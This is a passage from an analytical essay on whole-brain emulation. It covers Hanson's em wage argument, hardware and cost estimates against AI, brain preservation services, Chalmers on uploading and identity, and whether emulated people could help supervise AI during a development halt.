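He explained to Gizmodo how competition would set an em's wage:

wage = h + C/n + e

Here h is the cost of renting and running the hardware, C is the cost of training an em for the job, n is the number of trained copies, and e is the extra needed to get two productive ems to compete for the work. With a million copies, C/n is negligible, so the wage falls close to h. According to a 2016 review on Econlib, Hanson calls this outcome Malthusian because ems would multiply until their pay barely covered their hardware.

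The argument is strongest if ems arrive before other AI can do the same jobs. In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson wrote that at past rates of progress, ordinary AI would need two to four centuries to reach human level in a typical subfield, and that ems would probably be ready sooner. In 2019 he still thought AI was probably at least a century away, according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. The summary of his 2023 talk *What if Cheap Emulations?* describes the age of ems as possibly beginning in the next century.

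Hanson has also acknowledged that the AI that comes to dominate the economy might take "more alien forms" than emulations (quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*). But he has bet the researcher Matthew Barnett that emulations will come before AGI built without copying a brain. In autumn 2024, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave Hanson a 3% chance of winning, on Barnett's question *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*.

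Even if computers take many jobs from people first, he expects ems to win back many of those tasks. In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, also on Overcoming Bias, he argues that computers have been gaining on people largely because computer hardware keeps improving and brains don't. Ems would run on the same hardware as other software, so that advantage would disappear. He also thinks brain software is unusually well integrated, while artificial software relies on separate modules and decays faster as people modify it. In the book he gave at least a 5% chance that his analysis would be a useful guide to the future, and in this later post he raised it to 80%.

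That prediction begins when ems are as cheap as the median human worker. The 2026 memo with the one-year schedule estimates what ems would cost at first.

### The hardware for one emulation

Nobody knows how much computing an emulation needs, because nobody knows how much biological detail it needs. Zanichelli and colleagues note that the estimates for a human brain in the 2008 roadmap ran from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations a second. They work out two cases themselves, and the memo uses the more detailed one. It divides each neuron into five compartments with their own ion channels, and its synapses weaken with heavy use and recover within seconds. The program updates everything 10,000 times a second:

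Neurons: 86 billion × 3.45 million operations a second ≈ 3.0 × 10¹⁷

Synapses: 170 trillion × 80,000 operations a second ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹

Synapses account for 98% of the total computation. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, can do about 67 trillion operations a second of the kind this requires, so the calculation would need about 200,000 H100s. Fetching every synapse from memory at every step would take the full memory bandwidth of about nine million H100s.

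Nearly all of that computation is unnecessary, because a typical synapse receives a signal only about once a second. Between signals, its state decays along a known curve, so a program can ignore the synapse until the next signal arrives and then calculate its state. This takes about 100 operations per signal, which cuts the synapses' share to 1.7 × 10¹⁶ operations a second.

The neurons still require 3.0 × 10¹⁷, however, so the total can't fall more than about 47-fold. Zanichelli and colleagues expect this method to reduce the total by several orders of magnitude even in the detailed case, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. The memo assumes a 10- to 50-fold reduction.

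The number of chips then depends on memory. Each H100 holds 80 gigabytes, and the chips together must hold the state of every synapse whether or not it is active. At 16 bytes per synapse that is 2.7 petabytes. The 2025 report's model can't form lasting memories, and the extra variables for learning roughly double the total. Storing some numbers less precisely brings it back to about 3.5 petabytes. The memo gets below that by deleting weak synapses:

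| Weak synapses deleted | Memory needed | H100s (rounded) | Cost per hour at $2 a chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 petabytes | 40,000 | $80,000 |
| A moderate share | 2 petabytes | 20,000 | $40,000 |
| Most | 1 petabyte | 10,000 | $20,000 |

The memo's central cost estimate is $40,000 an hour. The match with Schons's 20,000 chips is a coincidence, since his estimate is for the simplest possible neurons. The memo assumes that a detailed brain model still works properly after losing so many synapses, which nobody has shown. A deleted synapse can't strengthen later, so an emulation might perform well on its first day and learn badly afterwards. If researchers can't delete any synapses, and the variables for learning need full precision, the memory rises to about 4.5 petabytes and the cost to over $110,000 an hour.

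### How fast it could think

An emulation that ran faster than a brain would do more thinking for the same hourly rent. The memo estimates that one running on 20,000 chips could reach about five times human speed.

Each step of the simulation covers 100 microseconds of brain time, so the chips have 100 microseconds to finish a step at natural speed and 20 at five times natural speed. Each chip takes about 11 microseconds to update its roughly 4.3 million neurons. At five times natural speed, that leaves about nine microseconds for updating synapses and exchanging signals with other chips. At ten times natural speed, the chips would have ten microseconds per step, which is too short to update the neurons alone.

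More chips would shorten the calculation, since each would handle fewer neurons, but the chips would still have to communicate. The memo assumes that they do so at every step, which may be too strict. Signals between distant parts of a real brain take several milliseconds to arrive, so chips simulating those parts could exchange them in batches. This might allow higher speeds, but it wouldn't make thought much cheaper. Simulating the neurons takes about 2,300 chip-hours per hour of thought, so at $2 per chip-hour, each hour of thought would cost at least about $4,600 at any speed.

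Hanson's ems are far faster. He expects a typical em to fit a career of a century or more into the time the economy takes to double. If the economy doubled every month, the em would have to think about 1,200 times as fast as a person. Each step of the simulation would then last 83 billionths of a second, in which light travels 25 metres. That speed would require hardware very different from that in today's data centres.

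The closest thing to a real test is the Fudan simulation of 86 billion neurons, and it ran much more slowly than the memo's estimate. Lu, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, report how long 14,012 chips took to simulate one second of brain time:

| Average spikes per neuron per second | Seconds of computing |
|---|---|
| 7 | 65 |
| 15 | 78.8 |
| 30 | 118.8 |

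The often-quoted speed of 1/120 is therefore the slowest case. A less active brain runs faster, but a straight line through the three results suggests that the machine would still need about 50 seconds if each neuron fired once a second, the rate used in the memo's estimate of operations. Much of the time apparently goes on work that doesn't depend on the number of spikes.

This simulation was also much simpler than the memo's model. It used leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, time steps ten times as long, and 47.8 trillion synapses, less than a third of the memo's number. It left out learning and signal delays between neurons. But its chips had only 16 gigabytes of memory each, a fifth of an H100's, and better chips and software should help a great deal.

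Lu and colleagues did test the simulation on something like a task. The man whose brain scans supplied the estimated wiring rated how pleasant he found a series of pictures. They estimated the input to his visual cortex from a scan made while he looked at the pictures, fed that input into the model and used the resulting activity to predict his ratings. The correlation between the predicted and actual ratings was 0.575 over 30 trials. But the input came from his brain's response to the pictures, so the model didn't have to process the pictures themselves.

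The claim that emulations will run in real time is therefore an engineering forecast. If a detailed emulation on 20,000 H100s ran no faster than the Fudan simulation did at its best, an hour of its thought would cost $2.6 million.

### What an hour of thought would cost

If the memo is right about speed, an hour of an emulation's thought would cost $40,000 at human speed or $8,000 at five times human speed. A senior professional costs about $200 an hour, so the emulation would be 40 to 200 times as expensive as the kind of person it copies.

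AI is much cheaper than either the human professional or the emulation. By the memo's figures, the leading models in 2026 cost $10 to $30 per million tokens of output, and a token is about three-quarters of a word. A 2,000-word document is about 3,000 tokens, so it costs 3 to 9 cents. If the same document takes three hours of human thought, the professional charges $600 and the emulation costs $24,000 to $120,000.

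That comparison somewhat understates the cost of AI, because current models often write long passages of reasoning before they answer, and customers pay for those too. A difficult document might also need several drafts. But even if the AI used a million tokens in all, it would cost only $10 to $30, and the emulation would be 800 to 12,000 times as expensive.

Hardware gives a more direct comparison than price, since a company may sell below cost or add a large margin. The memo assumes that one copy of a leading model needs 8 to 16 H100s. The 20,000 chips needed for one emulation could then run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of the AI. If future models need 100 chips each, the same hardware could run 200 copies. Each copy of a language model can also serve many users at once, which widens the gap.

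The supply of chips would also limit the number of emulations. The memo uses a forecast that the world will have AI chips equivalent to 100 million H100s by the end of 2027. All of them could run 5,000 emulations, and 1% of them could run 50. The million copied workers that Hanson imagined would need 200 times the forecast supply.

### What it would take to reach $200 an hour

Matching the professional at human speed requires a 200-fold fall in cost. Chips have improved by more than that before, but the parts that matter most to an emulation have improved relatively slowly. Zanichelli and colleagues give growth rates for processing speed and moving data, and compare two leading supercomputers, from 2004 and 2024, whose memory differs by a factor of 540. The table shows how long a 200-fold fall would take if cost fell as fast as each measure has improved.

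| Measure | Improvement every two years | Years for a 200-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Processing speed | 3 times | 10 |
| Memory capacity of leading supercomputers | 1.9 times | 17 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6 times | 23 |
| Bandwidth between chips | 1.4 times | 31 |

These rates describe performance, not price, so they are only a rough guide. An emulation also needs large amounts of memory and constant communication, so the 10-year figure is probably too optimistic unless AGI speeds up chip design, which it might.

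Electricity is another obstacle. An H100 can draw about 700 watts, so 20,000 of them can draw 14 megawatts, compared with about 20 watts for a human brain. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that comes to about $1,100 an hour before cooling. Even if the chips were free, the emulation running at human speed would cost more than the professional.

Better software alone can't close the gap if the emulation stores each synapse separately. At $2 per chip per hour, $200 rents 100 chips for an hour, with eight terabytes of memory in total. Divided among 170 trillion synapses, that is less than half a bit each, too little to record one yes-or-no fact about each synapse. An emulation running at five times human speed could use 500 chips for the same cost per hour of thought, but it would still have only about two bits per synapse.

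### Training a smaller imitation

A cheaper approach would be to stop simulating synapses and train a smaller neural network to imitate the emulation. In a similar process called distillation, AI companies often train a small model on the outputs of a large one.

AI might need far less computing than an emulation to do the same work. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith estimated that about 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match the human brain's performance on tasks, given the right software. That is about 14,000 times less than the detailed brain model needs when it updates every synapse at every step, and hundreds of times less than when it updates only the active ones. Unlike detailed brain models, ordinary neural networks can also use the circuits in AI chips that speed up large matrix multiplications. With those circuits, one H100 can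 reach about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the computing might cost as little as $2 an hour.

Carlsmith's estimate doesn't cover how to find such a program, though. It is also about matching what a brain can do, and a program could do that without resembling any particular person.

How hard it is to find the program depends on what data the imitation can learn from. If the brain divides cleanly into regions, researchers could record the signals entering and leaving each region of the emulation and train a small network to replace that region. Every second of running the emulation would provide a huge amount of training data. If the regions are too entangled for this, the imitation might have to learn from behaviour alone, which provides far less data.

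An emulation that talked without pause at 150 words a minute would produce about 12,000 tokens an hour. At $40,000 an hour, each token would cost more than $3, and developers train large language models on trillions of tokens. Adjusting an existing language model with the emulation's speech would need far less data, but the result would have the same weakness as a model trained on someone's diary.

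The memo's author guesses that imitating an emulation's next few seconds might be affordable, but doubts that an imitation could capture how a person's beliefs and memories develop over months or years. Learning this might require running the emulation for years of subjective time. One year at human speed would cost about $350 million, and someone who may be conscious would have to live through that year to generate the data.

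The cost of training the imitation might matter much less than whether it was good enough. Hanson's formula divides the training cost, C, by the number of copies, n. If 10,000 copies each worked 2,000 hours, a training cost of $350 million would add only $17.50 per hour of work. Ordinary work would require only the person's skills, and a developer who wanted those could train an AI on the work of many experts without emulating anyone.

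### Why cheaper chips would not close the gap

If chips became 200 times cheaper, an emulation could match today's professional, but the AI would become cheaper too. Let E be the number of chip-hours an emulation needs for a task, A the number an AI needs, and c the price of a chip-hour. The relative cost is:

(E × c) ÷ (A × c) = E/A

The price of chips cancels out. An emulation gains on AI only through improvements that reduce E by more than A.

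Some improvements might do that. Deleting synapses helps only emulations, and the same might be true of chips that calculate only when a signal arrives. Zanichelli and colleagues describe one such system, Intel's Hala Point, which has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. Matching a human brain's neuron count would take about 75 of these systems, but matching its synapse count would take about 1,300, and their neurons are simpler than the memo's. AI developers also keep finding ways to reduce A, and they have far more money and many more researchers.

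The memo gives another reason to doubt that emulations would catch up. Evolution had to build the brain from cells, with slow signals and whatever learning rules chemistry allowed. Much of the brain's activity controls the body or does other things that legal or engineering work doesn't require. A faithful emulation would have to reproduce all of this, while AI developers can leave it out.

Hanson's best reply is that mental work is extremely varied, and older technologies often survive where tasks vary a lot. People still walk although they have cars. He thinks emulations would stay competitive at many jobs unless someone invented AGI in one sudden leap, which he considers very unlikely. But even gradual progress to AGI would weaken his argument, because once AGI exists, few mental tasks remain at which an emulation would be better, and it would have to be much better to justify its cost.

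Economists often point out that a worker can stay employed even when someone else is better at everything, because the better worker's time is limited. This principle, called comparative advantage, might protect living people, who don't need AI chips to think, but it would do little for emulations, which would compete with AIs for the same chips. The owner of 20,000 chips could rent them to one emulation or to hundreds of AIs, and would choose the emulation only if it earned more than the AIs combined. If AI became more productive, companies would pay more for chips, and h in Hanson's formula would rise.

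### Jobs that need a human mind

Emulations might still find work where customers refuse to deal with an AI. Some people may want a human therapist, priest or judge, however good the AI is. Others may pay for a human performer or companion. Some might pay extra for a mind whose values they trust.

But living people could do most of this work for much less. The emulation would cost at least 40 times as much as a human therapist who charges $200 an hour. If AI had taken over other jobs, more people would want this work, and their pay might fall. Customers who insist on a human might also reject an emulation, because they may want someone who has a body, grows old and can be held legally responsible. A rule requiring a human judge would help emulations only if the law counted them as human.

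Emulations would have a better chance of competing with AI where customers want a particular person. If people would pay $50,000 for an hour with a famous teacher or musician who is fully booked, an emulation of that person could make a profit at $40,000 an hour. But extra copies would soon push the price down, and a cheap AI imitation would satisfy some customers. Because scanning destroys the brain, most emulations on the market would be of people who had already died and whose brains had been preserved well enough to emulate.

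## Reasons to build emulations other than cheap labour

If AI can do most work more cheaply, people who still pay for emulation after AGI will want something AI can't provide. Some hope to live on as emulations. Others want emulated people to help keep advanced AI under control, or want a working brain to experiment on. A long delay would matter less to people whose brains can be stored for a century than to those who want emulations to supervise the first superintelligence, since those emulations would be useless if they arrived two years late.

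### Brain preservation as an alternative to rushing AI

About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from illness. This gives AI companies an argument for speed, since a cure that arrives next year doesn't help anyone who dies today. In February 2026 Bostrom published a simple model of this argument, without endorsing it as a policy. The model assumes that a person has 40 years left and that a safe superintelligence would extend this to 1,400. If building it now has a chance p of killing everyone, the person can expect 1,400 × (1 − p) years, which is more than 40 if p is below 97%.

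Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston, who led the survey of neuroscientists on memory and emulation, answered in August 2026 with an essay proposing brain preservation instead. He argued that society would feel less pressure to take enormous risks for quick cures if dying people could wait in storage for safe medicine. He has also written a book in favour of preservation. Even the Cryonics Society, which promotes the practice, calls the essay speculative.

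Bostrom's model gives a rough sense of how much brain preservation might strengthen the case for waiting. Zeleznikow-Johnston cites a survey in which doctors gave a median 25% chance that future medicine could revive a well-preserved patient. If someone who waits gets 40 ordinary years and then a 25% chance of 1,400 more, their expected lifespan is 390 years, and rushing is better only if p, the risk of catastrophe, is below 72%. If the chance of revival is 5%, rushing is better whenever p is below 92%. Reliable preservation would make waiting more attractive, but someone who cared only about their own lifespan would still accept a terrible risk to everyone else.

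Preservation might not slow AI companies down either. Zeleznikow-Johnston doubts that their leaders are hurrying because they fear death, since most are middle-aged and have decades left. He thinks money and power are more likely motives. Preservation might remove a good excuse for rushing without changing those motives.

### What providers offer and how many people want it

The most ambitious service comes from Nectome, a small company in Oregon. *Less Dead*, published in March 2026 by the company's founder, Aurelia Song, describes a procedure that pumps fixative and antifreeze through the whole body soon after death. The company would then store the body at −32°C. Song won a prize in 2018 for preserving a pig's brain well enough to trace the connections between its neurons.

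The procedure has to begin within 12 minutes of death. After that, swelling and clots block the brain's small blood vessels, and the chemicals can't reach all of the tissue. Nectome therefore accepts only people who plan their deaths under laws that let doctors prescribe lethal drugs to the terminally ill. More places now have such laws. Illinois's took effect in September 2026 (Associated Press, *She lived to see 'Deb's law' take effect*, 2026). In Oregon, two doctors must agree that the patient has less than six months to live.

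Nectome's full price for a preservation is $250,000, although early buyers could pay as little as $20,000, according to Max Harms in *Nectome* (2026). Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), visited the company and found that it had not yet preserved a client. It had practised on donated bodies and on young, healthy pigs, but its clients will mostly be old people with damaged arteries, who may take close to an hour to die after swallowing the lethal drugs. Harms bought two preservations and wants Nectome to succeed, but he gives a 45% chance that the preservative chemicals will fail to reach every part of the brain in at least a quarter of cases.

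A cheaper service allows much more time after death. Sparks Brain Preservation's *Services* lists a price of $45,000 for fixing a brain with chemicals and storing it at refrigerator temperature. Sparks, a nonprofit, thinks preservation may still be good enough 24 to 48 hours after death, especially if the body stays cool, though it stresses that the science is unsettled. Nectome's 12-minute limit is for preserving every synapse, while Sparks considers whether enough structure survives for some future technology to use. Today's scanning methods would need preservation close to Nectome's standard, because software can't follow an axon through tissue that has broken down.

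Few people have signed up for either kind of service or for traditional cryonics, which freezes bodies at much lower temperatures. Harms reports that the two largest cryonics organisations have each preserved about 250 people in 50 years, and that almost certainly fewer than 50 people are preserved worldwide each year. Song expects Nectome alone to preserve thousands a year within a few years, which Harms calls wildly over-optimistic. Harms roughly estimates that 500,000 of the people who die each year could afford Nectome and arrange the kind of death it requires. If one in a thousand of them were interested, Nectome would have 500 clients a year.

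These numbers are a poor guide to how many people would upload if it worked. Some people who won't pay for a gamble might pay for a proven procedure, but a person can also want preservation and still refuse uploading. Nectome asks its clients whether they would allow a destructive upload, and suggests they might prefer to wait 100 years, or until 1,000 others have tried it and liked it.

Brain researchers disagree about whether they would want brain emulation. The McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* collects the views of six researchers at MIT. Caitlin Lienkaemper doubts that she would be alive in any meaningful sense as thoughts on a computer, because she considers her body as much a part of her as her thoughts. Davy Deng finds that people in Silicon Valley lean forward when he mentions brain emulation, while people in Boston look suspicious. Six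 researchers at one university are too small a sample to measure demand, but early demand could easily come from a few enthusiastic groups.

### Whether better medicine would remove the need

Amodei said in August 2026 that curing most human disease will be possible in about 5 to 10 years, and he doubts that uploading will arrive that soon. If he is right about both, most people alive after AGI will be able to extend their lives without uploading.

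Zeleznikow-Johnston thinks uploading a well-preserved brain would be considerably easier than reversing ageing in a living body. That may be true of the finished technologies, but partial progress in medicine can help patients, whereas an incomplete emulation doesn't save anyone. A treatment that adds five years, for example, gives the patient time to wait for the next one.

However, medicine can't help people who are already preserved. Fixative bonds the proteins in their cells together, so a brain preserved this way won't start working again when it warms up. To revive it, doctors would have to undo those bonds throughout the brain, and uploading might well be easier. Demand for emulation is therefore most likely to last among people preserved before AGI.

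Longer lives would also make uploading a worse bet for the healthy. Let s be the chance that an upload works and really is the person who agreed to it, U the years it would live, and B the years the person would otherwise have left. On expected years alone, uploading is worthwhile if:

s × U > B

Someone with six months to live who could gain 50 years should accept if s is above 1%. But someone who can expect 1,400 years with or without uploading gains no extra years even if success is certain, and would need another reason to upload, such as wanting to think faster or live in a virtual world. A healthy person also could not make an emulation as a backup in case of accidents, because the scan would destroy their brain.

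### Whether an upload would be the same person

The value of emulations depends partly on philosophical questions. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) asks separately whether an upload would be conscious and whether it would be the original person.

Chalmers imagines tiny devices replacing a brain's neurons one at a time, each doing exactly what the old neuron did, so that the person's behaviour never changes. It is hard to believe that replacing one particular neuron could make their consciousness vanish. If it faded gradually instead, the person would sincerely insist that nothing had changed while losing most of their experience. He thinks it far more plausible that consciousness would stay throughout, in which case a complete upload would be conscious too.

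The argument assumes that a device can copy everything relevant a neuron does. Someone who thinks consciousness depends on living tissue can also accept one of the strange outcomes. No agreed measurement can settle the matter. Lienkaemper points out that even a theory that worked for human brains might not hold for machines.

The question of identity is harder, and Chalmers gives an argument on each side. Suppose a scan leaves Dave's brain intact, so that Dave and a digital copy both exist. Most people would say the biological one is Dave and keeps his house and his friends. But if the copy isn't Dave while the original is alive, it is hard to see why killing the original would turn the copy into him, which suggests that Dave would not survive destructive uploading.

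Suppose that devices replace 1% of Dave's brain each month. It seems absurd that he would die in any particular month, so after 100 months the wholly artificial system should still be Dave. The process could take hours or minutes instead, and there is no obvious speed at which it would start to kill him. Replacing everything at once is the fastest version of the same process, which suggests that a person would survive destructive uploading.

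These conclusions can't both be right. Chalmers thinks the best reply to the first argument is that Dave survives as both beings, as he might if surgeons put the two halves of his brain into different bodies. He thinks the best reply to the second is that the intermediate stages matter. A ship whose planks are replaced one by one remains the same ship, but an exact replica built from scratch is a different ship. Chalmers leans towards thinking people would survive destructive uploading, though he would hesitate to try it. He is reasonably confident that they would survive gradual uploading.

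The methods AGI could most readily improve are destructive. Gradual uploading needs a device that can attach itself to a living neuron, learn its behaviour and take over its function, and nobody has a design for one. People who would accept only gradual uploading might therefore have to wait much longer than the lag.

Chalmers also considers reconstructing a person from records such as letters, videos and medical scans. This might appeal to the families of people who died without preservation, and a superintelligence might do it very well. But as with the language model trained on a diary, many different minds would fit the same records. A widow might enjoy the company of a good imitation of her husband, even if he didn't benefit from it himself.

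Philosophers disagree about whether a person would survive being uploaded. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, which asked about a machine that destroys a person and builds an exact physical duplicate elsewhere. About 38% leaned towards calling this survival and 31% towards calling it death. The 2020 edition asked about uploading, and about 27% chose survival and 54% death. If uploading became common, people might change their minds for reasons largely unrelated to the philosophical arguments. Chalmers expects that most people would accept gradual uploading once their friends had gone through it and seemed the same.

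### Emulated people as a way to keep AI safe

MIRI, where Harms works, has long argued that superintelligent AI will probably kill everyone unless governments stop its development. Two of its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, don't think people are clever enough yet to make such AI safe. They want a worldwide halt, during which scientists would find ways to make people more intelligent, possibly by uploading them. The smarter people would then work on making AI safe. Soares has suggested that regulators would find this path easier to oversee, because it is clearer what success would look like.

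A more modest plan is to copy a few trusted people and have the copies, which would work faster than living people, supervise AI systems. The main objections in the 2026 memo with the one-year schedule apply here too: the copies would come too late and cost far more than living people with good AI tools.

Nobody could be sure that the copies deserved the trust people had placed in the originals. According to the memo, slightly wrong update rules might leave an emulation effectively drunk or insane, and even a perfect copy would face circumstances that no human has faced. At five times human speed, it would live through 20 years in a data centre in four calendar years, after which most people would hesitate to vouch for it.

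The author also argues that developers can see more of what happens inside an AI and will have tested it far more thoroughly. This is less convincing. Researchers could record every neuron of an emulation too, and in both cases the difficulty is interpreting the data. People also have thousands of years of experience in judging one another, though this would help only if the emulation was accurate.

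Making an emulation superintelligent would be riskier still. If a common sedative can disturb memory, a change large enough to turn someone into a genius could disturb almost anything. Supporters of uploading have suggested enhancing many people slowly and together, so that no one person gains too much power. But a rival developer not tied to the design of a human brain could probably move faster, so the plan again depends on everyone obeying a halt.

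Other people would use an emulation as a record of human values. One LessWrong contributor thinks a program fully loyal to a person would have to contain something close to an emulation of that person, because people's values are about as complicated as their minds. The memo's author replies that language models have already learned a lot about human values from human writing, and that researchers can interview living people instead.

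Unlike a person being interviewed, an emulation could be reset to the same state each time, so researchers could ask it the same question a thousand times with different arguments and find out which of its opinions were stable. It would be much less useful for finding out what someone would believe after a century of reflection, because that would take 20 years at five times human speed and there would be no original to check the answer against.

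### How long a halt would have to last

By the memo's calculation, the 0.3 months that $100 million might save on a 12-month project would add at most 0.9% to the chance of finishing before a halt collapses. More generally, if the halt has a constant chance h of collapsing each month and the work takes T months, finishing Δ months sooner adds about:

h × Δ × e^(−hT)

This is largest, at Δ/(eT), when the halt lasts on average exactly as long as the work.

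A real halt is unlikely to have exactly the most favourable value of h, so the author uses 0.3%. The author then multiplies this by a 1% chance that emulations are useful for safety and the world agrees on a halt, and by a ten-point fall in the risk of catastrophe if they arrive in time:

0.003 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.000003

So $100 million would reduce the risk by three in a million, which the author thinks is probably a poor return compared with other work on AI safety. But if the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, that reduction would save about 24,000 lives in expectation, at roughly $4,000 each, which is similar to what the best health charities achieve. All three factors are guesses, though, and any of them could be ten times too high or too low.

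The 12-month figure also depends on AI doing nearly all the research, but MIRI wants to stop AI development before AI can do that. Without AGI's help, T would be decades. The table assumes that the halt has a 5% chance of collapsing each year. It uses Schons's main estimate for human emulation, then that estimate plus 20 years.

| Time to build | Chance the halt lasts that long | Most that one month saved could add |
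|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 95% | 3.1% |
| 22 years | 32% | 0.14% |
| 42 years | 12% | 0.07% |

A halt that would almost certainly be long enough with AGI's help would probably be too short without it. Each month saved also does less good, so early spending would have to save 6.6 months in the 22-year case to do as much good as saving 0.3 months in the one-year case. Saving 6.6 months may be easier, though, because no AGI would redo the early work and $100 million is several years of the field's current budget. The case for funding emulation as a safety measure is therefore strongest for people who expect a long halt that begins before AGI.

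Such a halt might make emulation harder in other ways. Yudkowsky has called for a worldwide ban on large AI training runs, and inspectors would probably enforce it by monitoring large collections of chips. An emulation might need 20,000 of the same chips, so the inspectors would have to check that a data centre said to be running a brain wasn't training an AI.

### Emulations as research tools

Schons also wants emulations for research. A generic emulation would be enough, so nobody would have to settle whether a copy is the same person as the original. Researchers could read the activity of every neuron, switch off any they chose, and then return the brain to exactly its earlier state, none of which they can do with a living person.

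Emulations would be most useful for short experiments. A million experiments of one second each would take 278 hours of brain time and cost about $11 million at the memo's price of $40,000 an hour. But many antidepressants take weeks to work. Running one emulation for six weeks would cost about $40 million, or $8 million at five times human speed, and a company could run a trial with many real patients for that money.

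Drugs also act on molecules, and an emulation may leave many of these out. If a model doesn't include the protein that a new drug blocks, researchers have to specify how the drug changes each type of neuron, which is often what they hoped to find out.

The knowledge gained from building an emulation is a good reason to start one, but not necessarily to finish it, because AGI might learn most of what it wanted before the emulation was complete. It would have to discover how synapses change, what each type of cell does and how to test a model against a living animal, all of which would help medicine directly. Jeffrey Brown, another of the researchers the McGovern Institute interviewed, thinks serious work on emulation is valuable because it forces people to face some of the hardest problems in neuroscience.

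Some questions do involve the whole brain, such as how a seizure spreads or what changes when a person loses consciousness under anaesthetic. A mouse emulation might answer many of them with about a thousandth of the hardware. Researchers would need a human one to study language, complex reasoning or illnesses that mice don't get. AGI might find a way to study those with fewer resources too, but a complete human emulation would at least be a good way to check its theories.

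### Consent to a fatal scan

Anyone who wants a destructive upload has to die before the scan or because of it. Nectome's procedure fits existing law because the drugs cause the death, and the team starts work only after a nurse confirms it. But the brain may run short of oxygen while the person is dying. Preservation would work better if it began while the heart was still beating, but it would then be what kills the patient.

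Doctors already face a similar question about transplants. In *A new proposal for organ donation sparks concern*, Stein (2026) reports on a proposal to let people who choose euthanasia die by having their vital organs removed, and describes the ethical concerns as substantial. If lawmakers reject that proposal even though the organs would save other patients, they are unlikely to allow a fatal scan whose benefits are much less certain.

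The plan to copy trusted people has an even bigger legal problem. The ideal candidates would be healthy and at the height of their abilities, but Oregon's law covers only people who are about to die. A government that wanted to scan healthy volunteers would have to make it legal to kill them. If it copied dying people instead, illness might already have affected their judgement.

People can agree to be scanned, but their emulations have to live with the results. Nectome interviews its clients about what they would want, including whether it should cremate them if the world becomes terrible. These instructions are useful but can't cover everything. For example, someone who agreed to be copied once might have objected strongly to being copied a thousand times.

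### Failed copies and legal rights

The first human emulations will probably have faults. If Chalmers is right that a perfect copy would be conscious, a faulty one could be too, and it might be in pain or terrified and unable to say so. Researchers could reduce this risk by running early versions for only a few seconds and looking for the patterns of activity that accompany pain. They could also save an emulation's state when they stopped it and restart it after fixing the fault. This seems much better than deleting it, but they would still be experimenting on what might be a person.

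Working emulations would be easy to abuse. Their owner could run them on a private server, hidden from inspectors, and they couldn't leave, strike or call the police. Catherine Liang, also quoted by the McGovern Institute, lists access, consent, ownership and the legal rights of digital minds among the concerns. Current law doesn't answer even simple questions about emulations. A preserved person is legally dead, for instance, so their heirs will have inherited their property years before an emulation wakes up.

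People who oppose rights for AI might also oppose them for emulations. One reason, which Pope Leo XIV has raised about AI, is that people must remain responsible for what machines do. This concern partly applies to emulations, though one that remembers a human life is very different from today's AI. If an owner adjusted an emulation's brain and it then made a harmful decision, the owner might try to blame the emulation.

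### Who would pay for it

After AGI, companies and governments would probably control most of the AI that does research, and they would have to decide how much of it to use for emulation. Research on cancer and dementia would compete for the same laboratories. Millions of people have these diseases, their families vote, and medicine could help many of them sooner. Cryonics organisations have preserved only several hundred people, who can't speak for themselves.

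These people's savings couldn't pay for much either. Harms estimates that Nectome will set aside about $30,000 for each client's long-term care. If that grew by 5% a year after storage costs, it would take 72 years to reach $1 million. The microscopes for the first human scan would cost billions. Preserved people would have to rely on costs falling enormously or on somebody's generosity.

They might also have to survive the arrival of superintelligence. The post *planning for preservation in the age of ai*, from the same series as Nectome's announcement, considers the possibility that superintelligence will arrive within a couple of decades and kill everyone.

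If civilisation survives, emulation may not need widespread support. Harms points out that a single dying billionaire could transform Nectome's finances. One or a few very rich people who wanted to be uploaded could likewise pay for the microscopes and research needed for the first scan. Once the equipment existed, scanning the next person would cost much less.
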